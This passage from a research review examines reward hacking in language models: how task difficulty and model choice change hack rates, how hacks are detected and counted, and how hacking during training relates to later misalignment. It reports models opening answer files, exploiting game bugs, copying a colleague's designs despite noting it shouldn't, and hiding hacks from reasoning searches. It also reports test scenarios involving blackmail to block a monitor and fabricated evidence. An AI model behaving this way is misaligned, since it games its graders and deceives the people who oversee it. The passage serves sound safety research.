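One recipe, which used a lower learning rate, slightly reduces the average errors because both the simulator and the five real runs predicted its onset exactly. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the researchers' rule would have assigned them all the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so the simulator still does much better. But it needs reference runs on the same set of problems and a reliable way to label hacks.

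The researchers then used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the training problems, and tested them in real runs against four more standard orders. Although the loophole was the same, onset came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders, so the models trained for almost twice as long before half of their rollouts were hacks.

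## Why does the same setting produce different hack rates in different models and tasks?

An experimenter can change how often models use a planted exploit by making the honest task harder or easier, without changing the exploit itself. Different models also hack at very different rates when given the same task and exploit. The same hint level or file location therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on the hack rate.

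### Harder tasks with the same exploits

Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps while leaving two exploits in place: a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code.

| Game | What changed | Easiest | Hardest | What the bug does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 | Completes short guesses with letters from the secret word |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 | Allows a larger disk on top of a smaller one |
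| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 | Lets any two neighbouring tiles swap places |

Five models played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in total. For most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each rate (near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points), but the same upward trend in most combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

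Hack rates differ partly because a model has more to gain by hacking a harder game. In Tower of Hanoi, moving n disks honestly takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 127 for seven. If the bug removes the size rule, the puzzle takes only 2n − 1 moves, which is 5 for three disks and 13 for seven. The bug then saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest.

Difficulty can also affect whether a model finds the exploit, because a model that expects to fail may search more widely. In one game of Wordle with only two guesses, a model read the source code, found the bug and planned to use it. It then searched the filesystem for anything else that might reveal the word, and opened the answer file.

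Something similar happened in *CheatBench*, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, when Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a given target. A planted log gave the location of a colleague's designs. Phan and colleagues report that the model searched for them only after running seven checks on its own designs without success. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the colleague's work, then opened the file with its next command. These are single runs, so they can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that an experimenter who measures discoverability on easy tasks may underestimate it on hard ones.

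### Do models hack when hacking is simpler?

Thaman proposes that models hack when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution, given how they search. The evidence comes from the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which covers processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets from many files. Thaman left grading scripts and metadata where models could reach them, as many public benchmarks do, rather than planting exploits.

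Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard version can have 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more decoys and more hidden checks. A typical successful honest attempt took 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Thaman describes the available exploits as the same in both versions.

| Model | Hack rate, standard | Hack rate, hard | Hard rate expected from longer runs alone |
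|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

All 13 models that Thaman tested, including four not in the table, hacked more on hard tasks, which fits the proposal. If each model's hack rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would be 1 in 8,192. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never hacked on standard tasks but occasionally did on hard ones, although neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

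However, much of the rise could simply come from longer runs. Suppose that every tool call carries the same small chance of a hack. Going from 12 calls to 23 would then raise a hack rate of r to

1 − (1 − r)^(23/12).

The last column of the table shows the result. The calculation is rough because it applies the same two medians to every model, but it comes close to the actual hard-task rates for the models that hacked most. For o3 and R1-Zero, it predicts slightly more hacking than Thaman found.

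The calculation is less accurate for the six models that hacked in less than 1% of standard tasks. All six hacked more on hard tasks than longer runs alone would predict, which suggests that difficulty has a further effect. But the standard rates for these models are also the least precise. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's standard rate runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, and a true rate of 2.6% would predict a hard rate of 4.9%, above the 3.9% that Thaman found. Chance could explain the gap for any one of these models, but it is a less convincing explanation for all six.

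Thaman later built a hardened version of the benchmark without the decoy folder and other material that might help a model cheat. The extra decoys in the hard tasks may therefore also have given models more to exploit, in which case the exploits did not stay the same.

A hack's simplicity also can't be enough to make models use it. Copying from the grading file, as o3 did, was a much shorter route than honest work, yet most models rarely hacked on tasks of this kind. Even on hard tasks, R1-Zero didn't hack in about 78% of cases. Two difficulty levels also can't show whether hacking begins at a threshold, as Thaman suggests, or rises gradually, as it did in Roth and colleagues' games.

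Hack rates may depend on the chance that honest work will succeed, as well as on how much work it takes. A game of Wordle with two guesses is no longer than one with six, but the model is much less likely to win it honestly. Thaman's chained tasks, in which each step uses the results of earlier ones, also suggest this. Hack rates rose sharply when chains reached five steps, then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or limits hidden from the model, and so the first where the model can't confirm that its honest work is right. Because this happens at the fifth step in all four kinds of task, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length.

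Thaman also kept the honest tasks the same and made the exploits harder by removing metadata, randomising intermediate outputs, checking each step and protecting the grader. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The fall fits the proposal, but almost any theory of hacking would predict it, because some of the changes made exploits impossible rather than more complicated.

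### Easier problems during training

The difficulty of the honest task also affects whether models learn to hack during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with essentially the same loophole as in SimHack, where the model can replace the grader's test function with its own. They used three problem sets of equal size, and before training the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

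Every run on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. These are shares of training runs, not rollouts. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the model no longer produced many correct answers. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy set.

Wong and colleagues doubled the easy runs from 400 steps to 800 to test whether easy problems only delayed the hacking. The extra steps made little difference. If the easy set had only postponed hacking by 70 steps, nearly all of those runs should have been hacking well before step 800. But with ten runs per set, the difference between 100% and 60% is only four runs, and a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence for the delay is stronger, with a p-value below 0.001.

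Easy problems probably reduce hacking for the same reason as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. When more rollouts earn full marks without hacking, a successful hack has a smaller advantage, so training reinforces it less.

Deng and colleagues' result seems to suggest the opposite, since hacking started earlier when the model trained on easy problems first. But they only reordered a fixed set of problems, so the hard ones came last, whereas Wong and colleagues changed the set itself. Both results make sense if hacking spreads fastest when the model meets many problems it can't solve honestly.

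### The same tasks with different models

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but after pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark's standard tasks, V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of work. They solved similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%), so difficulty with honest work probably doesn't explain R1-Zero's higher hack rate. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, but other parts of the later training differed too.

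CheatBench (September 2026) is a broader comparison of nine agents in ten categories. Most categories contain a clue that leads to a finished answer or other reference material. The board games offer access to a game-playing engine, and the software tasks leave the real fix in the project's Git history. The prompts make clear that the user expects independent work, usually without listing what the agent mustn't do. An attempt counts as cheating even if it fails, so these rates don't include P(succeed given try).

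| Agent | Maths research | Menial computation | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | Overall, all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 43% | 100% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 100% | 55% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 40% | 93% | 5% | 75% |
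| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of the nine agents and Grok 4.7 the highest, but the ranking changes between categories. On board games, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 93% of runs and Fable 5.1 in 2%, while on knowledge work, such as preparing a report for a client, Gemini cheated in 40% and Fable in 100%. One of the ten categories in the overall rate, sycophancy, measures how far a user's opinions shift the model's estimates, so the overall rate is not strictly a share of runs.

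The type of exploit can change the order too. On Roth and colleagues' full set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a planted answer file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast opened answer files more often (56.3%) than it exploited bugs (32%). The ability to win without hacking didn't explain the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of the games in which they didn't hack (58.3% and 56.9%), but their average hack rates were 9.5% and 25.9%.

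Gray Swan, an AI security company, released its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hack rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Since 0.8% of 25 is less than one scenario, Gray Swan must have run the scenarios several times or given partial scores.

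Three models appear in both comparisons.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5 hacks far less than the other two models in both comparisons. Which of the other two hacks more differs between the comparisons, and all three rates are lower in Gray Swan's tests. A percentage from either source describes a model on a particular set of tasks, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a new experiment.

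On some sets of tasks, hack rates differ much less between models. The UK AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. The models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with no clear link to capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. An experimenter therefore can't reliably predict a new model's hack rate from its general ability.

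### What a low rate could mean

These overall rates don't show whether a model missed the exploit or found it and declined to use it. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests, but one could have missed most of the exploits while the other noticed most and declined to use them. In that case, a clearer hint would affect the two models very differently, as with the buried and announced exploits.

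A capable model might also solve the task before it has a reason to explore the environment. This would produce a lower hack rate on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if the exploit and the model's willingness to use it stayed the same. Opus 5.5's zeros in five of CheatBench's ten categories could include such cases, as well as exploits that it missed or declined.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty. But an agent can be suspicious without saying so, and suspicion may be more common in runs where the agent has found the exploit, so the comparison doesn't rule this out. To tell whether a model missed an exploit or declined to use it, researchers need a record of what the model saw and what it did next.

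### One hint level across several models or task sets

If a researcher gives five models the same hint, trains them on the same tasks and compares their later misalignment, the models will probably hack at different rates, for reasons that may also affect misalignment. Comparing Golechha and colleagues' Olmo and GPT-OSS models raises the same problem.

Comparing several hint levels doesn't solve the problem if the researcher averages over models, because some models may have no room to change. In CheatBench's menial computation tasks, six of the nine agents already cheated in every run, so a clearer hint couldn't raise their rates. Opus 5.5 cheated in 10% of runs, so its rate could rise by up to 90 percentage points. The average effect of the hint would therefore depend heavily on which models the researcher included.

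Adjusting statistically for each model's starting rate may not be enough either. On Thaman's benchmark, moving from standard to hard tasks raised DeepSeek-V3's hack rate by 3.3 percentage points and R1-Zero's by 8.4. But V3's odds of hacking rose more, by a factor of 6.7 compared with 1.8 for R1-Zero. V3's factor is very uncertain because its starting rate was low, but the example shows why researchers shouldn't assume that a change of setting adds the same number of points, or multiplies the odds by the same amount, in every model.

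Using several task sets creates a similar problem because the sets usually differ in difficulty. If a researcher pairs a strong hint with hard problems and a weak hint with easy ones, the difference in difficulty could cause much of the difference in hacking. The researcher could detect this mismatch before training by closing the loophole and measuring how often each model solves the problems in each set.

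The safest comparison is between hint levels within one model and one task set, repeated for each combination of model and task set. A short pilot can show at which hint levels the hack rate still has room to rise or fall. Researchers could also choose a different hint for each model so that all the hack rates are about the same. But a stronger hint may make hacking seem more acceptable as well as easier to find, so models with matched rates could still have had different impressions of whether hacking was allowed when they learned to do it.

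## How is the realized hack rate measured, and which version of it is the dose?

To use the hack rate as a dose, researchers must decide which rollouts count as hacks, then combine those decisions over a training run that may contain tens of thousands of rollouts. Either step can greatly change the result.

### Deciding whether a rollout is a hack

| Method | A rollout counts as a hack if | What it can miss | What it can wrongly count |
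|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model touches the planted exploit | Hacks nobody planned | A file opened out of curiosity |
| Two graders | It passes a vulnerable grader and fails a secure one | Copied answers that are correct | Honest solutions with bugs |
| Counterfactual test | The model fails when the hint is false or the loophole is closed | Hacks that don't use that hint or loophole | Honest attempts that fail by chance |
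| Model as judge | Another model reads the record and calls it a hack | Hacks that look like ordinary work | Unusual but honest work |

The rule that flagged hacks in the wrapped text games also works on more realistic tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests to 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. A monitoring program recorded every read or write of those files. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol triggered the monitor in 34.5% of tasks and GLM-5.2 in 44.9%.

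The monitor records that a model opened a file, but not why. A note in the folder explained what the files were for and didn't forbid reading them. In runs whose prompt warned vaguely about a vulnerability, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, when an agent may still be looking around. The rule also counts disclosed copying the same as silent copying. In one task, for example, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution and used it, but disclosed this in its final report and offered to start again without the file.

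The rule also doesn't count any hack that doesn't involve the folder. Roth and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking, which is right only if every opened file counts as a hack.

Thaman checked a set of similar rules by hand, reading 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't. Three of the flags were mistakes, in which the agent had listed a folder but never used what it saw. None of the unflagged runs contained a hack, but with a sample of only 50, the rules could still be missing hacks in almost 6% of unflagged runs. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average in the unprotected environment, so if they also missed hacks in 6% of the rest, there would be almost as many missed hacks as flagged ones.

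#### Two graders

Each of EleutherAI's vulnerable graders accepts only a different kind of exploit, so comparing its score with the secure grader's can show which exploit worked without anyone reading the code. But in EleutherAI's training runs, buggy but honest solutions also passed a vulnerable grader and failed the secure one.

Copied answers are a bigger problem. When o3 took the log entries from the grading file, the entries were correct, so a secure grader would have accepted them. Comparing graders detects hacks that produce wrong work, such as quitting before the tests run, but not hacks that produce correct answers.

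#### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes the exploit and checks whether the model's success depended on it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, some maths prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The researchers replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model failed. Replacing the answer is a stricter test than deleting it, because a model that had copied the answer might still solve the problem honestly without it.

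A single rerun can make an honest model look like a hacker by chance. If a model ignores the hint and solves a problem 60% of the time, the rerun will fail 40% of the time. Several reruns with both the true and false hints would reduce this error but would require many more rollouts. For loopholes in the grader, the researchers avoided the problem by scoring the same response again with the loophole closed.

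#### Models as judges

A judge can recognise a hack that nobody planned, and can also consider context. Prasad and colleagues told their judges not to count exploiting the test data during exploration as a hack if it left no trace in the submitted solution. Agents often used the test labels to compare candidate models, so a rule that flagged every use of those labels would have given a higher rate.

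The two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of decisions overall. But on the task with no real pattern to learn, one judge classified 11.7% of runs as hacking and the other 21.0%, so any later analysis of that task would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges rely on a model's reasoning. At a threshold where the judge wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of hacks when it could read everything, but only 44% when it saw just the commands and their results. The researchers had told the models to look for exploits, so the judge may do better or worse on spontaneous hacks.

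If those error rates held in a new experiment, the measured hack rate would be

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate),

where sensitivity is the share of hacks that the judge catches. With the reasoning visible, a true rate of 10% would appear as about 13%, and a true rate of 90% as about 74%. With only the actions visible, the same true rates would appear as about 9% and 40%. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, provided that the error rates are the same in every condition. They often won't be. Judging by Hu and colleagues' results, a judge that relied on the reasoning would probably miss more hacks when the prompt forbade hacking.

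Visible reasoning can also be misleading. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, one grader accepted any negative number, and some models worked through the problem normally and then added a minus sign to the answer. The researchers instead cut the reasoning off at various points and forced the model to answer. A model that relies on a shortcut can often earn the reward after very little reasoning, whereas an honest one usually needs most of it. They grouped responses by how much reasoning was needed to earn the reward and asked a language model to compare the groups. It correctly identified another exploit, an answer hidden in the problem number, without labels showing which responses were hacks. The method would probably work less well for exploits that take as much reasoning as the task itself.

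### Noticing an exploit and using it

A hack rate counts only the use of an exploit, which a model may have noticed long before. In the dashboard task, DeepSeek v4 Pro twice noted the gap in the appearance checks and declined to exploit it, then exploited it at step 112. It also undid two changes that had altered the dashboard's appearance, at steps 67 and 88. If the run had stopped at step 100, it would have counted as honest.

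With only 2 such cases in 77 rollouts (2.6%), the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%.

The researchers then restarted the run many times from just before the decision. When they told the model in a message that the missing check was working again, it no longer cheated. Telling it that the repair was still pending had little effect, so a reminder about the check doesn't alone explain the change. This is good evidence that the gap in the checks helped cause the hack in this run, but it doesn't show how often such gaps cause hacks in general.

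A model can notice an exploit without mentioning it, so its reasoning is an incomplete record of what it notices. Golechha and colleagues searched their models' reasoning for words related to hacking. When the larger Olmo had both the synthetic documents and the hints, it hacked without mentioning it, so anyone relying on a word search would have concluded that it hadn't noticed the exploits.

Successful hacks alone can't show how often an agent that notices a shortcut goes on to use it. Prasad and colleagues ran another judge over runs that both of their main judges had called hacks. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in between 88.4% and 100% of these runs, while Kimi K2.5 did so in only about half of its 34. Suppose an agent showed awareness in 45 of its 50 hacking runs. If it also recognised the shortcut in 5 honest runs, it used the shortcut in 90% of the runs where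 it noticed it, but if it recognised the shortcut in 150 honest runs, the figure would be 23%. Experimenters therefore need to check the honest runs too, and record whether the exploit appeared on screen, whether the model opened or described it, whether it tried it and whether it earned a reward.

### The elicited hack rate

Telling a model to hack is a more direct way to measure discoverability. If the model is willing to follow the instruction, its success depends mainly on whether it can find the exploit and carry it out.

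Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the company's models, describes using this approach to clean up training tasks. A dedicated hack agent searched each environment for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, guided by examples from earlier experiments. Xiaomi fixed what the agent found and reran the agent until it could find no exploit in any environment. The share of environments that the agent could hack after each round is a form of elicited hack rate.

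Before training, an experimenter could use the same kind of agent to compare planted exploits, for example by having it make 100 attempts to find an answer file at each of several depths. The agent could also check that the control condition contains no exploit, since an unplanned one would give the control models a dose too. Xiaomi's agent found many exploits that the company hadn't seen during training.

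An environment may still be hackable even if a hack agent finds nothing, so Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts during training in case the model discovered a new hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but Xiaomi also set their reward to zero, so the rate was low partly because hacking wasn't reinforced and partly because there were few opportunities to hack.

Bercovich and colleagues used elicitation on a larger scale, telling models to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks. They ran more than 40,000 attempts and confirmed that 331 of the tasks were hackable. The final attempts on those 331 tasks also show why the elicited rate doesn't measure discoverability alone.

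| Model | Hacked | Solved honestly | Earned no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 2% | 29% |

Opus had the lowest elicited hack rate, but it was also the least likely to fail. It solved many tasks honestly even though the prompt told it to look for exploits, perhaps because it was reluctant to hack or found the honest solution easier. Its low rate is therefore weak evidence that it was worse at finding exploits. Because the instruction also makes models search harder, the elicited rate is most useful for comparing exploits when the model and instruction stay the same.

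### Estimating hacks too rare to see

Before training, a hack may be too rare to measure by counting, even if training could later amplify it. Researchers can try to estimate its rate with importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model sometimes hacks after it starts its reasoning with a remark about skipping the tests, but writes that opening only once in a million rollouts. A researcher can supply the opening and let the model continue. If 20% of the continuations are hacks, this opening accounts for 0.2 hacks per million rollouts, or one in five million.

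In practice, a helper model writes many different openings. The researcher weights each resulting hack by

probability of the opening under the original model / probability of the opening under the helper.

Hacks that follow openings the original model would rarely write therefore count for very little.

EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS 20B while finetuning it on examples of exploits. The helper was a copy of the same model, finetuned on exploits without any reasoning. When this copy reasoned about a problem, it often reasoned towards an exploit in a style fairly natural for the original model. The researchers used the first words of that reasoning as openings. To check the estimates, they also counted hacks directly in 64 attempts at each test problem at the earlier stages of training.

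The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. At the first stage, the model hacked in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. A researcher who trusted that estimate would have concluded that even a long training run was unlikely to contain a hack. The estimates were much closer later in training, although they were noisy enough that some exceeded 100%.

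The method failed early in training because the helper's openings were about exploiting the grader, while most of the model's early hacks seemed accidental, with ordinary reasoning that ended in code that exploited it. Of the 56 hacks found at one early stage, 62.5% had no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. At a later stage, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 hacks. The absence of these words doesn't prove that a hack was accidental, but the trend suggests that hacking became more deliberate during training. Multiplying the chances of noticing, trying and succeeding can therefore seriously underestimate the early hack rate.

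The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first few stages, the trend correctly separated the six cases in which hacking would later exceed 10% from the ten in which it wouldn't. However, eight of those ten came from a control model that had never trained on exploits, so the trend was mostly just telling the two models apart. EleutherAI considers the test too easy, and used supervised finetuning instead of reinforcement learning. The trend could help researchers spot an emerging hack, but the estimated rate is far too inaccurate to serve as a dose.

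### Four candidate doses

Even if researchers could label every rollout perfectly, they would still have to turn a changing hack rate into a single number. They could use

- the hack rate before training
- the hack rate at the end of training
- the cumulative share, meaning the share of all training rollouts that were hacks
- the share of positively rewarded rollouts that were hacks.

Two hypothetical training runs each have 300 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. In each run, the hack rate is essentially zero until it jumps to 95%, where it stays. The jump comes at step 40 in one run and at step 240 in the other. In both runs, every hack earns the reward, and so do 20% of the rollouts that don't hack.

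| Candidate dose | Switch at step 40 | Switch at step 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | about 0% | about 0% |
| Final rate | 95% | 95% |
| Cumulative share | 82% | 19% |
| Share of rewarded rollouts | 96% | 54% |

The cumulative share is about 82% for the early run (260/300 × 95%) and 19% for the late run (60/300 × 95%). The early run contains about 63,000 hacks and the late run about 15,000, yet both have the same dose if it is measured by the initial or final rate.

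The rate before training can help predict how much hacking will happen, but it doesn't measure the hacking that training reinforced. The final rate doesn't measure it either, because a model can hack for a while and then stop. This happened in one of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo runs, so the final rate was low despite many rewarded hacks. The final rate also depends on the prompt used to measure it. Khalifa and colleagues' models, for example, almost stopped hacking once the passage describing the loophole was removed.

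The cumulative share counts those hacks, but it must include only hacks that occurred before the researchers saved the version of the model they tested. Golechha and colleagues generally tested a version saved just after hacking peaked. Later hacks could not have affected the results, so they shouldn't be part of the dose.

The share of rewarded rollouts that are hacks is closer to what the model learns from, but it also depends on how often honest work succeeds. If honest work succeeded 80% of the time in the example, the late run's share would fall from 54% to 23% with the same number of hacks. That may be sensible, because the model would have received much more reinforcement for honest work. But a difference in this measure could come from how easy the problems are instead of how much the model hacks, so researchers should also report the cumulative share.

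"Rewarded" also needs a careful definition. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, a failed solution could still earn a point for its format. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a successful hack if every attempt in the group earns the same reward. At a hack rate of 95%, all 16 attempts in a group would be hacks about 44% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. Golechha and colleagues skip updates for groups with identical rewards, and Xiaomi filters out groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. It would be better to count only attempts that scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those.

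This version of the rewarded share seems the best single measure for an experiment on what training does to a model. I would still keep the hack rate from every step so that other researchers can calculate the alternatives.

A benchmark score after training may be a poor substitute for these records of how much a model hacked during training. Roth and colleagues also tested four of their models on two benchmarks. Each model hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the `admin` folder tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench.

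### How many rollouts, and how many runs?

If a model never hacks in 30 rollouts, its true hack rate could still be near 10%. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of seeing no hacks is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Zero hacks in n independent rollouts rules out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 rollouts without a hack. Thaman gives exact confidence intervals even for models with no recorded hacks, and the upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tasks is 1.3%.

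A hack rate can also depend on the unit researchers count. In their main comparison of models, Roth and colleagues had each model play three text games in a row and counted the sequence as a hack if the model hacked in any game. If each game had an independent 20% chance of a hack, 49% of sequences would count as hacks. The actual games aren't independent, because a model that has hacked once tends to hack again, so there is no simple way to convert one rate into the other.

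*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends stating the unit, the number of independent runs, the rule for identifying exploits and the model's opportunity to inspect the tests. It also recommends reporting whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

The number of independent runs matters especially when the hack rate is treated as the dose. A training run with 76,800 rollouts gives a very precise measure of its cumulative hack rate, apart from labelling mistakes, but it is still one model with one training history. Two runs per setting therefore give two doses and two outcomes, however many rollouts each run contains.

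### What errors do to a dose-response curve

Random errors in measuring the dose make a dose-response curve look too flat. Suppose researchers train many models, estimate each one's final hack rate from 30 rollouts, and plot misalignment against it. Some of the models with the highest measured rates will, by chance, have hacked unusually often in those 30 rollouts. Their true rates are lower than measured, so their misalignment is lower than their measured rates would suggest. The reverse happens among the models with the lowest measured rates. The errors spread the points out horizontally without changing their height, so the fitted line becomes less steep.

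For a straight-line relationship with errors unrelated to the true dose or the outcome, the expected slope is

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true doses and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true hack rates are near 50% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 30 rollouts per model, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the slope shrinks to

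100 / (100 + 83) = 55% of its true value.

If misalignment really rose by 2 points for every 10-point rise in hacking, the plot would show a rise of only about 1.1 points. With 300 rollouts per model, the slope would be about 92% of its true value. More rollouts take little compute compared with more training runs, so researchers can usually avoid most of this error.

A judge's mistakes can have the opposite effect, making the line too steep. If a judge catches 82% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, the measured hack rate rises only from 5% to 82% as the true rate rises from 0% to 100%. The same change in misalignment is then plotted against a smaller change in hacking, which makes the line about 1.3 times too steep. If the judge caught only 44% of hacks, the line would be about 2.6 times too steep. More rollouts would not help, because the judge would keep making the same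 mistakes.

Errors in the measured hack rate do the most damage when they are correlated with misalignment, the outcome being studied. If training makes some models both more misaligned and better at hiding their hacks, a judge will miss more of those hacks, and the most misaligned models will have measured doses that are too low. This could flatten the dose-response curve or even reverse it. A rule that detects use of the planted exploit is safer because it doesn't depend on what the model admits, but it would still miss hacks by a model that switches to an unplanned exploit.

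## Do equal hack rates have equal effects on the model?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that models with the same hack rate often behave differently after training, which would make even a perfectly measured hack rate a poor indicator of the dose. Some models that learned to hack reliably went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, while others behaved much as they had before training.

### The same model at the same hack rate

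Jose and Stastny provide the closest comparison, because they used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and one set of programming problems throughout. They scored each trained model on ten measures of misalignment. Eight come from Petri, an automated auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts out 101 scenarios with the model and rates its behaviour, for example whether it deceives the user unprompted. The other two measures are office scenarios:

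- **Monitor Disruption.** The model learns that its company is about to switch on a system that can detect misalignment. It also has information that it could use for blackmail to prevent this.
- **Frame Colleague.** The model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence.

The overall score is the average of the ten measures.

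Models that learned to hack became more misaligned when the prompt described the hacks without approving or forbidding them. When the prompt also requested hacking, or said that passing the grader was the only goal, models still learned to hack but were about as misaligned as models that never had. Both kinds of prompt contained the same working code, so the exploit was equally easy to find, and the difference in misalignment probably came from whether the prompt permitted hacking.

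This result may not hold for every model. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from permission in their six runs with different prompt endings.

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether synthetic documents could have the same effect as the permissive prompts. After training on documents that praised reward hacking, the model did approve of it, even when another model argued against it over several turns. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had only the neutral prompt, scoring worse on all ten measures. The four document-trained runs had overall misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five prompt-only runs.

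They used a permutation test to check whether this could be luck. The test measures how often shuffling the labels would produce a difference at least as large. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five. The actual grouping is the most extreme of these, because every document-trained run scored above every other run. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs.

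Some of the difference existed before any hacking. The documents alone raised the Monitor Disruption rate from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to the overall score. Mixing the documents with much more ordinary text didn't prevent this. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the comparison without the Monitor Disruption test, and the p-value rose only to 0.016.

| Without Monitor Disruption | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
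|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, learned to hack | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Document-trained, learned to hack | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |
| Document-trained, loopholes closed | 0.298 | 0.334 | +0.036 |

Reinforcement learning on the exploitable tasks raised misalignment about four times as much in the document-trained model as in the original. After learning to hack, the original model reached only the misalignment score that the document-trained model had before this training.

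Both sets of models finished with hack rates near 100%, but the document-trained models started hacking earlier, so they produced more hacks in total and received a larger dose by cumulative share. Jose and Stastny argue that this made little difference, because the model learns almost nothing from a group of attempts that all hack. Misalignment in the document-trained runs stayed flat after the hack rate levelled off, which supports their argument.

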